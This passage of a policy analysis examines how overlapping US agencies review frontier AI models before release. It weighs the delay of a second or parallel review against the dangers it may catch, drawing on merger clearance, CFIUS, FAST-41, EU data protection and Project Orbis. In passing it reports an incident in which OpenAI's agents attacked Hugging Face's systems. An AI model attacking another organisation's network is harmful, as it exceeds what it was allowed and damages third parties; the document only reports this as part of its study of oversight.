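- **Critical infrastructure**, under Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.
- **Law enforcement and responsibility**, under FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson.
- **The White House accord**, under Clayton and Cairncross.

None of the task force's four leaders comes from Treasury, CISA or Commerce. The task force doesn't test models, so it need not delay any review. But it could recommend changing who does the testing, and until February a developer planning a spring launch can't be sure that the procedure it is preparing for will still apply.

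The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents.

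Michael has to design the system for those notifications. The day after the meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary incident practices, which include notifying the government. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The task force is supposed to work with Clayton, but its subject overlaps with that of Ferguson's committee.

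A developer whose agent breaks into another company's network could therefore hear from Michael's committee, CISA, CAISI, the FTC and the Justice Department. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argued that AI harms will be easier to address if everyone works from a shared factual record. The joint practices are an encouraging sign because three agencies agreed on one definition of a control incident. They also defined a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

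### Documented delay and inference

The known delays in Washington in 2026 are easy to date and hard to blame on overlap.

| Episode | What the record shows | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the order | Trump rejected a draft hours before its planned signing on 21 May and signed another on 2 June, 12 days later | That agencies were fighting over territory; David Sacks reportedly objected to the policy |
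| Fable and Mythos | Export controls lasted 18 days, after CAISI had tested the safeguards | That Commerce knowingly overrode a favourable CAISI finding |
| GPT-5.6 | Twelve days passed between the limited preview and approval of a broad launch | That one agency was waiting for another |
| Writing the August framework | The agencies finished by their 60-day deadline, according to Constantin | That they will work as smoothly on an actual model |

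Fable is the best American example of a reopened result, though it is imperfect because Amazon's report gave officials new information. New evidence may justify a second review, but the delay is harder to defend if officials already had the evidence and reopened the result only because a different office disagreed.

The framework is evidence against the claim that overlapping agencies cause delay, because three leads and several consulted officials produced a complicated document in 60 days. However, they were working to a date the president had set, and no company was waiting to launch a product that day.

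Nobody has published a count of days lost to case allocation, sequential testing or duplicate requests in an American AI review. In May, Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear how CAISI's voluntary agreements would interact with a separate compulsory review that officials were considering. The order made the review voluntary but didn't mention those agreements. The August framework might mention them, but it is still secret.

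### State laws and repeated reports

American states add more paperwork than delay for frontier AI developers, and neither California nor New York makes them wait for an official to approve a model. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model and to tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

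Slaughter and May lists Illinois for its rules on AI in employment and recruitment, which matter to companies selling hiring software but don't require a frontier model to be tested before release. The same article reports more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026, so a state could still add its own waiting period. If two states set waiting periods of different lengths, the longer one would in practice determine the national launch date, because a developer would find it awkward to withhold a public chatbot from one big state.

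Differing definitions of a reportable incident cause problems before deadlines do. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the European authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A company's lawyers have to check the same facts against each government's definition. This work delays the company's next model only if the same people also prepare that model's review file.

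Overlap can also slow rulemaking, as a federal rule on cyber incidents shows. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, missed its September 2026 target and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the White House was still reviewing it on 11 November. Industry had complained about overlap with existing federal duties, but also about the rule's scope and cost, so the years of delay can't all be attributed to duplication.

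### American testing before British testing

In September 2026 a press report claimed that Washington had asked developers to finish testing with the US government before giving their models to the UK AI Security Institute. Kelly passed on related reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold new models from the institute. If the press report is right, American officials made two reviews run one after the other when they could have run at the same time.

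Suppose the American review takes 30 days and the British one takes 20. Both finish by day 30 if they run at the same time, but the British review finishes on day 50 if it starts after the American one ends. No British law makes the developer wait for the institute, though, so the developer may well launch on day 30 and leave the British to test a model that the public already has. Running the reviews in sequence would then make the release less safe without delaying it.

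That drawback could be serious. Transformer found that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. The developers choose what to include, and CAISI's results may be secret. Still, this is the most direct evidence available that a second government reviewer finds problems in frontier models.

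The United States may have reasons to test a model before Britain does. Copying an unreleased model with its safeguards removed onto more computers is dangerous, and American officials might want to know what it can do before any foreign government does, even a friendly one. These reasons support controlling access carefully more than they support making Britain wait until every American test is complete, since the two governments already have a memorandum on sharing research and testing.

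### Merger disputes between two agencies

American merger control is the closest measured example of a dispute over which agency conducts a review. The Justice Department and the FTC enforce largely the same merger law, but only one investigates a given deal. Until they agree which one, neither can properly start questioning the companies, their customers and their competitors. American merger lawyers call this allocation of cases "clearance".

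The 30-day waiting period keeps running while the agencies argue over which of them will review the deal. If they settle this on day 3, the winner has 27 days to decide whether the deal needs a full investigation, compared with five if they settle it on day 25. An agency with only a few days left may send a second request mainly to avoid running out of time, or ask the buyer to withdraw and refile. Either step delays the deal because of a dispute the companies had no part in.

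The agencies traditionally assign cases by experience, so the one that investigated the last merger of two software companies has a claim to the next. This puts each case with people who know the industry, but it also gives the agencies a reason to contest every case, since the winner strengthens its claim to later ones. The hardest disputes arise in new or converging industries, where both agencies have some experience.

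In March 2002 the heads of the two agencies signed an agreement that divided the economy between them by industry. FTC figures published at the time showed that, over roughly the previous two years, disputes had delayed about a quarter of the matters in which an agency sought permission to investigate. The average delay was about 18 working days, or 25 calendar days.

The figures show that disputes were common and often long, but not that a quarter of mergers lost 25 days, which would use up most of a merger's waiting period. The 25-day average covers only the matters that were delayed. Across all matters, the average delay was between four and five working days. The figures also include investigations that had nothing to do with a merger deadline, and the agencies published the figures to justify the agreement.

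The agreement settled the two agencies' dispute but lasted less than three months. It gave media and entertainment mergers to the Justice Department. Senator Ernest Hollings, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that controlled both agencies' funding, opposed this and threatened their budgets. The Justice Department withdrew from the agreement in May 2002 because of his opposition.

In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had set up to review competition law, recommended that the agencies try again and consult the relevant committees first. It also asked Congress to require a decision within a short period after filing, such as nine calendar days. Congress has not enacted that limit. The GAO reported in 2023 that conflicts between the agencies were infrequent, so the figures from 2002 are a poor guide to how often mergers are delayed now.

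Dividing reviews among agencies by industry would be harder for AI than for mergers. A merger of two hospital chains belongs fairly clearly to health care, while a frontier model may be good at hacking, biology and writing software for other AI systems, so an NSA expert and a biologist may both have to test it. Choosing a lead agency would be more useful than giving the whole review to one agency, which would leave some dangers unexamined.

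### The Starship licence

SpaceX's fifth test flight of Starship, its largest rocket, shows how a second agency can slow a decision without disputing who is in charge. In 2024 SpaceX said the rocket had been ready since early August, and that the FAA, which licenses rocket launches, had moved its estimate for the licence from mid-September to late November.

SpaceX had changed the rocket and the flight plan. It wanted to catch the returning booster at the launch site, which would spread a sonic boom over a wider area. A ring discarded in flight would also land in a different part of the sea. The FAA said SpaceX had submitted new information in mid-August and that the wider effects required the FAA to consult other agencies. The questions were about wildlife, on which the FAA isn't the expert.

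SpaceX complained that such a consultation could take 60 days and that new questions could restart the 60-day period. An agency with no power to license launches could therefore delay the FAA, which had that power. SpaceX considered the environmental risk trivial, but the FAA could answer that the existing licence already allowed further flights of the same design and that SpaceX had chosen to change the design.

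The FAA issued the licence on 12 October, and Starship flew the next day. SpaceX had waited about ten weeks after saying it was ready, though for part of that time it had not yet handed over all the information. The licence came more than a month earlier than the FAA had estimated. The consultation may have turned out to be simple, or public pressure may have hurried it. This case doesn't show which, and one prominent launch is weak evidence of the usual wait.

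For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a late change that brings in a new agency. Suppose the NSA has nearly finished testing a model when the developer adds a tool that lets the model order materials from a laboratory supplier. Experts on biological weapons now have a legitimate question that nobody had reason to ask on day 1. If the time allowed for their review starts on day 28, the developer faces a long delay because of one feature, and might do better to launch without it and add it later.

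### The case for a second agency

Governments often create overlap on purpose. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) described how Congress spreads related powers across agencies, and argued that improving coordination is often wiser than merging them. An agency that must consult another learns things it would otherwise miss and finds it harder to ignore a danger outside its main mission. Freeman and Rossi accepted that shared power can also lead to duplicated work, inconsistent rules and agencies that leave a problem to each other.

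The argument about errors is older. Landau (1969), in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, pointed out that engineers put backup parts in a machine so that it can survive the failure of any one of them. If two reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4%:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Independence is hard to achieve. Two agencies that use the same test questions, or rely on the same developer's report, will tend to miss the same dangers. At worst, they still miss 20% of dangers between them, and the second review uses resources without catching anything more.

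More reviewers also mean more false alarms. If each agency wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, and a single objection is enough to hold up a release, two agencies whose errors are independent will delay 19% of safe models, and three will delay about 27%. An agency that can only comment causes fewer of these delays than one with a veto, provided the lead agency is willing to reject weak objections.

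Dam licensing provides some evidence that comments alone can change decisions. DeShazo and Freeman (2005), in *Public Agencies as Lobbyists*, studied what happened after Congress made FERC give more weight to wildlife agencies' advice. They argued that pressure from those agencies made FERC's licences more protective of the environment. Whether this was worth the added time and cost depends on how much one values environmental protection compared with electricity.

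The argument about capture partly applies to AI. CAISI recruits from the companies it tests, while the NSA depends on the Defense Department, which buys AI systems and was in a dispute with Anthropic, so a developer with friends at one agency may have none at the other. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticized the order for giving the GAO no role in checking the NSA's classified work and for not requiring an unclassified summary for Congress. On that view, the decision about which models are covered has too little overlapping oversight.

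Overlap also gives lobbyists more officials to appeal to. Transformer described the Fable decision as the result of a "war of influence" among officials and business leaders. According to the same article, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Officials outside Commerce may therefore have helped both to start the shutdown and to end it. A developer without allies in the Treasury or the White House might have waited longer for access to be restored.

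An agency may also put in less effort when it expects another to do the job, as Ting (2003) showed with a mathematical model in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*. For example, CAISI might skip a difficult hacking test because it assumes the NSA will run one, while the NSA assumes CAISI already has.

### Measuring delay against missed dangers

Officials could measure the delay by recording what each review was waiting for on each day: a decision on which agency leads, another agency's turn, a document the developer had already given to another agency, or a repeat of finished work. They should count days spent on useful testing separately. With 40 reviews a year, a few months of these records would show whether assigning cases to agencies takes days or only hours.

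For missed dangers, two agencies could test the same model without seeing each other's results and then compare lists. Suppose CAISI finds 12 serious flaws, the British institute finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Together they have found 16. Biologists who estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping use a formula that also applies here:

total ≈ 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

About four flaws would remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the two teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is quite true. Both teams tend to find the easy flaws, so the real total is probably higher. If all 10 flaws the British team found were already on CAISI's list, the second review would have found nothing new and only added confidence in the first.

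These results would help to put a price on a second review. Suppose that 1% of models are dangerous, that the first agency catches 80% of those, and that the second catches half of the rest. The second agency then catches one dangerous model in every 1,000 it examines:

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001

If the second agency starts after the first finishes and adds 15 days at $10 million a day, each review costs $150 million in delay. Assuming it catches one dangerous model per 1,000 reviews, each catch would have to prevent more than $150 billion of harm to justify the delay. If the agencies work at the same time and the second adds no days, its main cost is staff. At $2.5 million a review, each catch would have to prevent more than $2.5 billion of harm. A second agency that found little would therefore be hard to justify if it worked after the first, but might still be worth having if it worked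 alongside it.

Officials should keep false alarms in the same records, along with the outcome of each objection. An agency is mostly causing delay if the lead agency, after further tests, rejects nine in ten of its objections, but it is probably catching real errors if developers keep changing their models in response to them. Someone outside both agencies should do the counting, since each has an interest in blaming the other for the delay.

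## Whether a single window or shared review shortens the wait

When agencies' reviews overlap, the usual remedy is a single window, where a developer files once for all of them. By itself, this removes only duplicate paperwork, but officials can combine it with four other designs that each remove a different delay.

| Design | What changes | Delay it removes | Delay it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single window | The developer files once | Duplicate requests for the same records | Agencies can still start late or wait for each other |
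| Lead agency | One agency keeps the timetable and collects the others' views | Disputes over who runs the review | Late answers, unless the lead can enforce dates |
| One decision-maker | One body gives the final answer | A second agency overturning a favourable finding | The time needed for testing |
| Simultaneous review | All the agencies start on the same day | Waiting for another agency's turn | The slowest agency's own work |
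| Reliance | One agency accepts another's test results | Repeated tests | The first agency's queue |

A government can adopt any of these without the rest. It could have one decision-maker who consults five agencies one after another, or five agencies that start their reviews at the same time but each require a different form.

### Three agencies and one deadline

Suppose three agencies need 10, 15 and 20 days to review a model. The developer waits 45 days if they work in sequence and 20 if they all start at once. The wait falls by the full 25 days only if every agency has what it needs on the first day. If the 15-day review depends on the results of the 10-day one, the developer waits 25 days.

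More agencies also mean more chances for somebody to be late. If each one independently finishes on time in 90% of cases, all three do so in only 73%:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

If agencies' delays are independent, each of three agencies would have to be on time in about 96.5% of cases for all three to be on time in 90%. With six agencies at 90% each, all six would be on time in only 53%.

These figures count an agency as late if it misses its own date, even when that doesn't delay the answer. If a late agency always overruns by 10 days, the agency with the 10-day job still finishes by day 20. Only the other two can delay the answer past then, so the developer gets it by day 20 in 81% of cases. Agencies can also be late for the same reason, such as a government shutdown, which makes their delays overlap.

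Suppose the single window sends the file to all three agencies on day 0, but nobody has the authority to tell the third agency when to start. That agency is busy, so it opens the file on day 30 and finishes on day 50. In practice, the developer can't launch until the last agency finishes, so it waits five days longer than in the 45-day sequence, even though it filled in only one form.

A lead agency needs some power over the others to keep them from delaying the review. It could set binding dates, send disputes to a senior official who must answer within days, or treat silence as no objection. The last option is the quickest, but the review would lose the biologists' opinion whenever they were too overworked to reply. It is safer to use with agencies that have a minor interest in the case.

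### Foreign-investment screening

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) checks whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security. It is probably the closest American precedent for a shared AI review, because its nine permanent member agencies assess partly classified risks under fixed deadlines. Companies file once with the committee. Treasury chairs it and normally picks another agency to co-lead each case.

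A full filing, called a notice, can go through four stages:

1. **Review**, up to 45 days.
2. **Investigation**, up to 45 more.
3. **Extension**, 15 days, once, in extraordinary circumstances.
4. **Decision by the president**, 15 days, if the committee refers the case.

The total is 120 days. Companies can instead file a short declaration and get a response within 30 days, but the response may be a request for a full notice.

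In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counted 207 notices, of which 114 went to investigation. Officials took an average of 3.44 business days to accept a formal notice or comment on it, well under the limit of 10, so the single window worked quickly. After that, officials tended to use all the time they had. The median case took 45 days if it closed in review and 91 if it closed in investigation. A period that would end on a weekend or public holiday runs to the next business day. The FDA's approvals also bunched near its deadlines.

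Companies withdrew 61 of the notices and refiled 51 of those. According to Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm, the share withdrawn and refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 25% in 2025. In most withdrawals, the committee had told the companies that their deal posed a security risk, and the companies wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. Refiling may be better for them than a prohibition, but if they withdraw on day 90, they can face another 90 days or more of review. The committee's statistics count the two notices separately.

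The official times also leave out days when the clock was paused. Three lapses in government funding paused cases filed in 2025 for more than 120 days in total. The longest, from 14 February to 30 April 2026, affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security, but it stopped every statutory deadline for 76 days because the law pauses the whole committee's clock. A funding lapse at one member can therefore hold up a shared review, even if the other eight are ready to work.

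Once CFIUS clears a deal, neither the committee nor the president can normally reopen the case unless, for example, the companies gave false information or broke their agreement. An AI developer could plan a launch around that kind of assurance, which Anthropic lacked in June 2026.

Nobody has measured how long these reviews would take if each agency ran its own, so the figures can't show how much time the committee saves. Even with one filing, a chair and fixed stages, the committee often fails to settle a difficult case in 90 days.

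### FAST-41 and its claimed savings

FAST-41, named after Title 41 of a 2015 transport law, coordinates federal permits for large construction projects. Projects that choose to join get a lead agency, a kickoff meeting with all the agencies involved, and a timetable on a public website. The Permitting Council, made up of senior officials from the agencies involved, oversees the scheme. Its executive director mediates disputes over dates, and the White House budget office makes the final decision. The council's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026) reports 85 active projects in fiscal year 2025, up from 33 a year earlier. The scheme covers AI construction projects such as data centres, but not AI models.

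The Permitting Council says the scheme saves a lot of time. Its *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) calls the council's projects 23% faster than the government-wide average. Seven projects took an average of 2.8 years from the start of a full environmental study to the decision based on it, compared with 3.6 years across the government.

The government-wide average is a poor comparison because it doesn't account for differences between projects. Five of the seven projects that received all their federal permits that year were offshore wind farms, and wind may be quicker to review than a mine or a motorway. Resources for the Future's *How Long Does It Take?* found that solar and wind projects on federal land finished their environmental reviews faster than the average project of all types, though projects on land are only a rough guide to offshore wind.

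The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, repeated an earlier claim that looks even weaker, a figure of about 2.5 years for FAST-41 projects compared with 4.5 for the average project. Stepovich (2023), in *Is FAST-41 Permitting All that Fast?*, traced the council's claims to just four completed projects. One was Gemini Solar in Nevada, whose environmental study took 1.83 years. The council said FAST-41 had saved Gemini 3.7 years, but it had compared Gemini with the slowest project in its reference group, a hydroelectric scheme.

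| Comparison | Time for the study | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest project | 5.58 years | 3.7 years |
| Average project | 2.30 years | 5.6 months |
| Median project | 1.98 years | 1.8 months |

The environmental study is also only part of the wait. Stepovich lists Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a power line between Iowa and Wisconsin, among the four projects the council treated as complete in its 2020 report. The council listed the line as completed again in fiscal year 2024. Statistics on the main study can therefore understate a developer's wait for its last permit by years.

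Government auditors at GAO could not at first judge whether the scheme had improved reviews, because the council had not yet issued the standard schedules needed to do so (*Infrastructure Projects*, 2019). By 2021 the council had adopted GAO's recommended methods for making those schedules.

*Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, found that the average pipeline needed 8.4 permits and had 5.0 in progress at once, so agencies did work simultaneously. But in 11 of 15 types of project, permits overlapped less when the researchers left out the environmental reviews. They inferred that the environmental review brought the agencies together, and that each tended to return to its own timetable afterwards.

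Their data give mixed evidence on speed. The median full environmental study took 30.2 months for projects in the FAST-41 programme and 41.2 for all the projects in the data. Permits to fill wetlands and other waters took much longer for the programme's projects, at 27.7 months against 10.4. The programme attracts big, complicated projects, which might explain the slow permits. The researchers warned against applying its permit times to projects outside it.

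Even with a single window or shared review, some steps have to wait for others. Army engineers can't choose the least damaging practicable design for a wetland permit until the range of possible designs is settled. Similarly, reviewers of an AI model can't finish testing a filter that the developer is still changing.

Stepovich argued that FAST-41 is weak because the executive director can't make agencies meet their dates, and that it may even add procedure. The law restricts late changes to the timetable but leaves every underlying legal requirement in place. Removing a requirement may save more time. For a gas project in Texas, the Forest Service expected to finish 67% sooner by using exemptions instead of an ordinary environmental assessment. That saving would come from a lighter review, so we can't infer much from it about coordination.

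A filing system probably helps most when one agency controls both the filing and the work. The Forest Service replaced paper applications for special uses of its land with an online portal, automated workflows and simpler internal reviews. The number of applications running past a 270-day legal limit fell by 84%, according to the Permitting Council. The agency reported this result itself. It also made several changes at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the portal alone.

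### The data-protection bottleneck

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives each company operating across borders one lead authority. Under this "one-stop shop" system, the lead is normally the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU office. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok have their main EU offices in Ireland, so much of the work on the biggest technology companies falls to the regulator of one fairly small country.

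The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other countries' regulators, who have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the regulators sit, settles the dispute.

In the WhatsApp case, Ireland's own work took much longer than resolving other regulators' objections. Ireland opened its investigation in December 2018 and circulated a draft in December 2020. Eight other authorities objected. The board ruled in July 2021, and Ireland announced a fine of €225 million in September. Ireland worked alone for 24 of the case's about 33 months. The objections helped raise the fine, which Ireland had originally proposed setting at between €30 million and €50 million.

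In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, claimed that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The Irish regulator disputed the group's account of its record. Having one lead authority spares companies from dealing with 27 regulators, but every other country has to wait for that authority.

EU lawmakers responded in 2025 with a procedural regulation that applies from April 2027. The lead authority will generally have 15 months to investigate, or up to 27 in the most complex cases, and simple cases should take no more than 12. Ireland's 24-month investigation of WhatsApp would have fit within the longest limit, so the new rules should mostly affect slower cases.

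These investigations usually concern products already on the market. Companies could keep operating while a slow regulator delayed fines and corrections, so they had little reason to complain. If AI review were compulsory before release, a slow lead agency would at least face pressure from a developer waiting to release its model.

### Cancer drugs reviewed in several countries

In 2019 the FDA started Project Orbis, under which it reviews some cancer drugs at the same time as regulators abroad. Australia and Canada joined first. The company files in several countries at about the same time, and reviewers hold joint calls and share their assessments, but each country makes its own decision.

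*Project Orbis* (De Claro and colleagues, 2020) describes the first year of shared review by the FDA and its partner regulators. The regulators received 60 applications for 16 projects and had approved 38 of the applications. The median gap between filing with the FDA and filing with a partner was 0.6 months. The median time from filing to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at its partners.

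For patients outside the United States, most of the benefit probably comes from earlier filing. Companies have often applied in smaller markets months after applying to the FDA, so filing at the same time removes that delay before review. The figures don't show that sharing the work made the FDA itself faster. Regulators had also selected promising drugs, and the study didn't compare them with similar drugs reviewed separately.

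In another version of the scheme, called reliance, the FDA can share its written reviews of a drug it has already approved, and the partner can use them instead of starting from nothing. This reduces repeated work but gives the partner no influence over the FDA's review.

Project Orbis is better evidence for simultaneous review than for a single decision-maker. Countries that want to make their own decisions can still start reviewing on the same day.

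### Shared reviews of AI models

In late 2024, the British and American AI institutes published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. Each institute ran its own tests, and they shared their findings. This showed that two governments can examine an unreleased model in the same period. But the institutes did not report how many days this saved, and any time saved would be lost if US tests had to finish first, as the United States has reportedly requested.

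Belfield expected government institutes in an international network to do most frontier testing, and outlined how this could lead to an international agency that would monitor countries' safeguards. He thought building such institutions could take years or decades, but two institutes could agree on a common file format and a shared starting date much sooner.

#### The EU AI Office

The EU avoided the Irish problem for general-purpose models by giving the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on them. A developer therefore cannot choose its lead regulator by choosing where to put its European headquarters. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one.

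Centralizing supervision in the AI Office gives the EU one decision-maker, but cases from all 27 countries go into the same queue. If the office falls behind, national regulators can't take over its cases. Developers don't need its approval before launch, so a backlog would leave models on the market with little scrutiny rather than delay their release. National authorities still supervise many products built on the models, so a company that uses a model in a medical device must also satisfy other regulators.

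#### A chair and a rule for allocating cases

Congress could copy CFIUS and replace the American order's three joint leads with one agency that receives filings, sets the dates and sends a single answer. It would also need a rule for allocating cases.

The rule could give cases to the NSA if hacking was the main concern and to CAISI otherwise, with two working days to settle any doubt. If the agencies still disagreed, CAISI would take the case automatically. Other agencies could still test the model, but the dispute could not use up the review period. The nine calendar days once proposed for merger cases would be too long here because they would take up 30% of a 30-day review.

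The chair could also keep a standing file on each developer. In 2025, Treasury began a similar scheme for foreign investors, the Known Investor pilot programme, which collects detailed information from them before they propose a deal. There are few AI developers and they file repeatedly, so officials could check a company's ownership, security and data centres once and then ask only what had changed.

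#### Secure computers and clearances

A shared secure test facility would save the developer from connecting its model to three government systems, and fewer copies would mean fewer chances of theft. But sharing one network can force the agencies to test one after another again. If three agencies each need it to themselves for eight days, testing takes 24 days, longer than the 20 in the earlier example. The facility would need enough capacity for the agencies to test at the same time.

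Staffing causes a similar problem. Khan, in the commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, pointed out that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to bring classified expertise into model testing don't exist in usable form. A biologist at a health agency can't help with a 30-day review if getting a security clearance takes months. Khan also thought sharing classified intelligence might be harder than gathering it.

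Agencies should give security clearances to a pool of specialists before developers submit any models, and agree in advance what each can see. They could also write unclassified versions of most test results. Otherwise, half the reviewers would not be allowed to open the file when the single window receives it on day 0.

### What could go wrong

Regulatory capture is easier when a developer that wants weaker rules has only one regulator to win over. Khan similarly argued that common audit standards reduce duplicate work but also let industry concentrate on influencing one set of rules. To counter this, Khan proposed publishing the testing methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. Separate agencies can also share a timetable and a filing system without adopting the same tests. But having more agencies provides little protection if they all use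 measurements supplied by the developers.

A single window creates a single point of failure. The 2026 funding lapse at Homeland Security stopped the CFIUS clock for everyone, and an AI agency's reviews could stall in the same way if it lost its director, funding or classified network. A law could name a deputy lead that takes over after three days, and let the other agencies' clocks keep running while one agency is closed. This helps only if the deputy already has access to the files and cleared staff, which costs money even in years when the deputy isn't needed.

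If a second agency accepts the first one's results, it also accepts the mistakes. In the earlier example of two independent reviewers, this would raise the share of dangerous models that both miss from 4% back to 20%. Agencies can limit this increase by sharing records and test equipment while reaching their own conclusions, as the drug regulators do.

Agencies can also repeat a sample of the tests. Suppose the first agency ran 50 tests and a faulty setup spoiled 10 of them. If a second agency reruns 10 at random, it has about a 92% chance of picking at least one spoiled test. If only one test was spoiled, the chance is 20%. Sampling works well for catching a widespread fault, but both agencies should run any test whose result could decide a release.

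These objections are much stronger against reliance and a single decision-maker than against a shared form or a common starting date, which is a good reason to introduce the form and the date first.

### A trial of joint review

A trial could compare joint reviews with separate ones. CAISI and the other agencies would randomly assign models from volunteer developers, including major updates, to a joint review or separate reviews. They would measure the time from the developer's first filing until the last agency answered, including every pause and refiling.

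If waits typically vary by about 15 days and joint review saves 10, the trial would need around 36 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 40 reviews a year, the trial would take a little under two years. It should also count the serious flaws that each group's reviewers found, because a faster review might not be worth the time saved if it missed more of them.

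The older schemes could supply better evidence sooner. CFIUS could publish how many days each deal actually took, counting refiled notices as part of the same case and leaving out company names. FAST-41 projects normally need more than $200 million of investment to qualify, so researchers could compare the waits of projects just above and just below that line. Those projects should be fairly similar, and a clear difference between them would be more convincing than the council's comparison with the government-wide average. Researchers would have to allow for smaller projects that sometimes join by other routes.

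For AI reviews, the most useful record would be the dates when each agency received the complete file, started work and finished. If the last agency to finish had usually also started last, the lead agency would need power over the slower agency's timetable. If the slower agency had started on day 0 but had more work to do, that power would achieve little, and the money would be better spent on giving it more testers.
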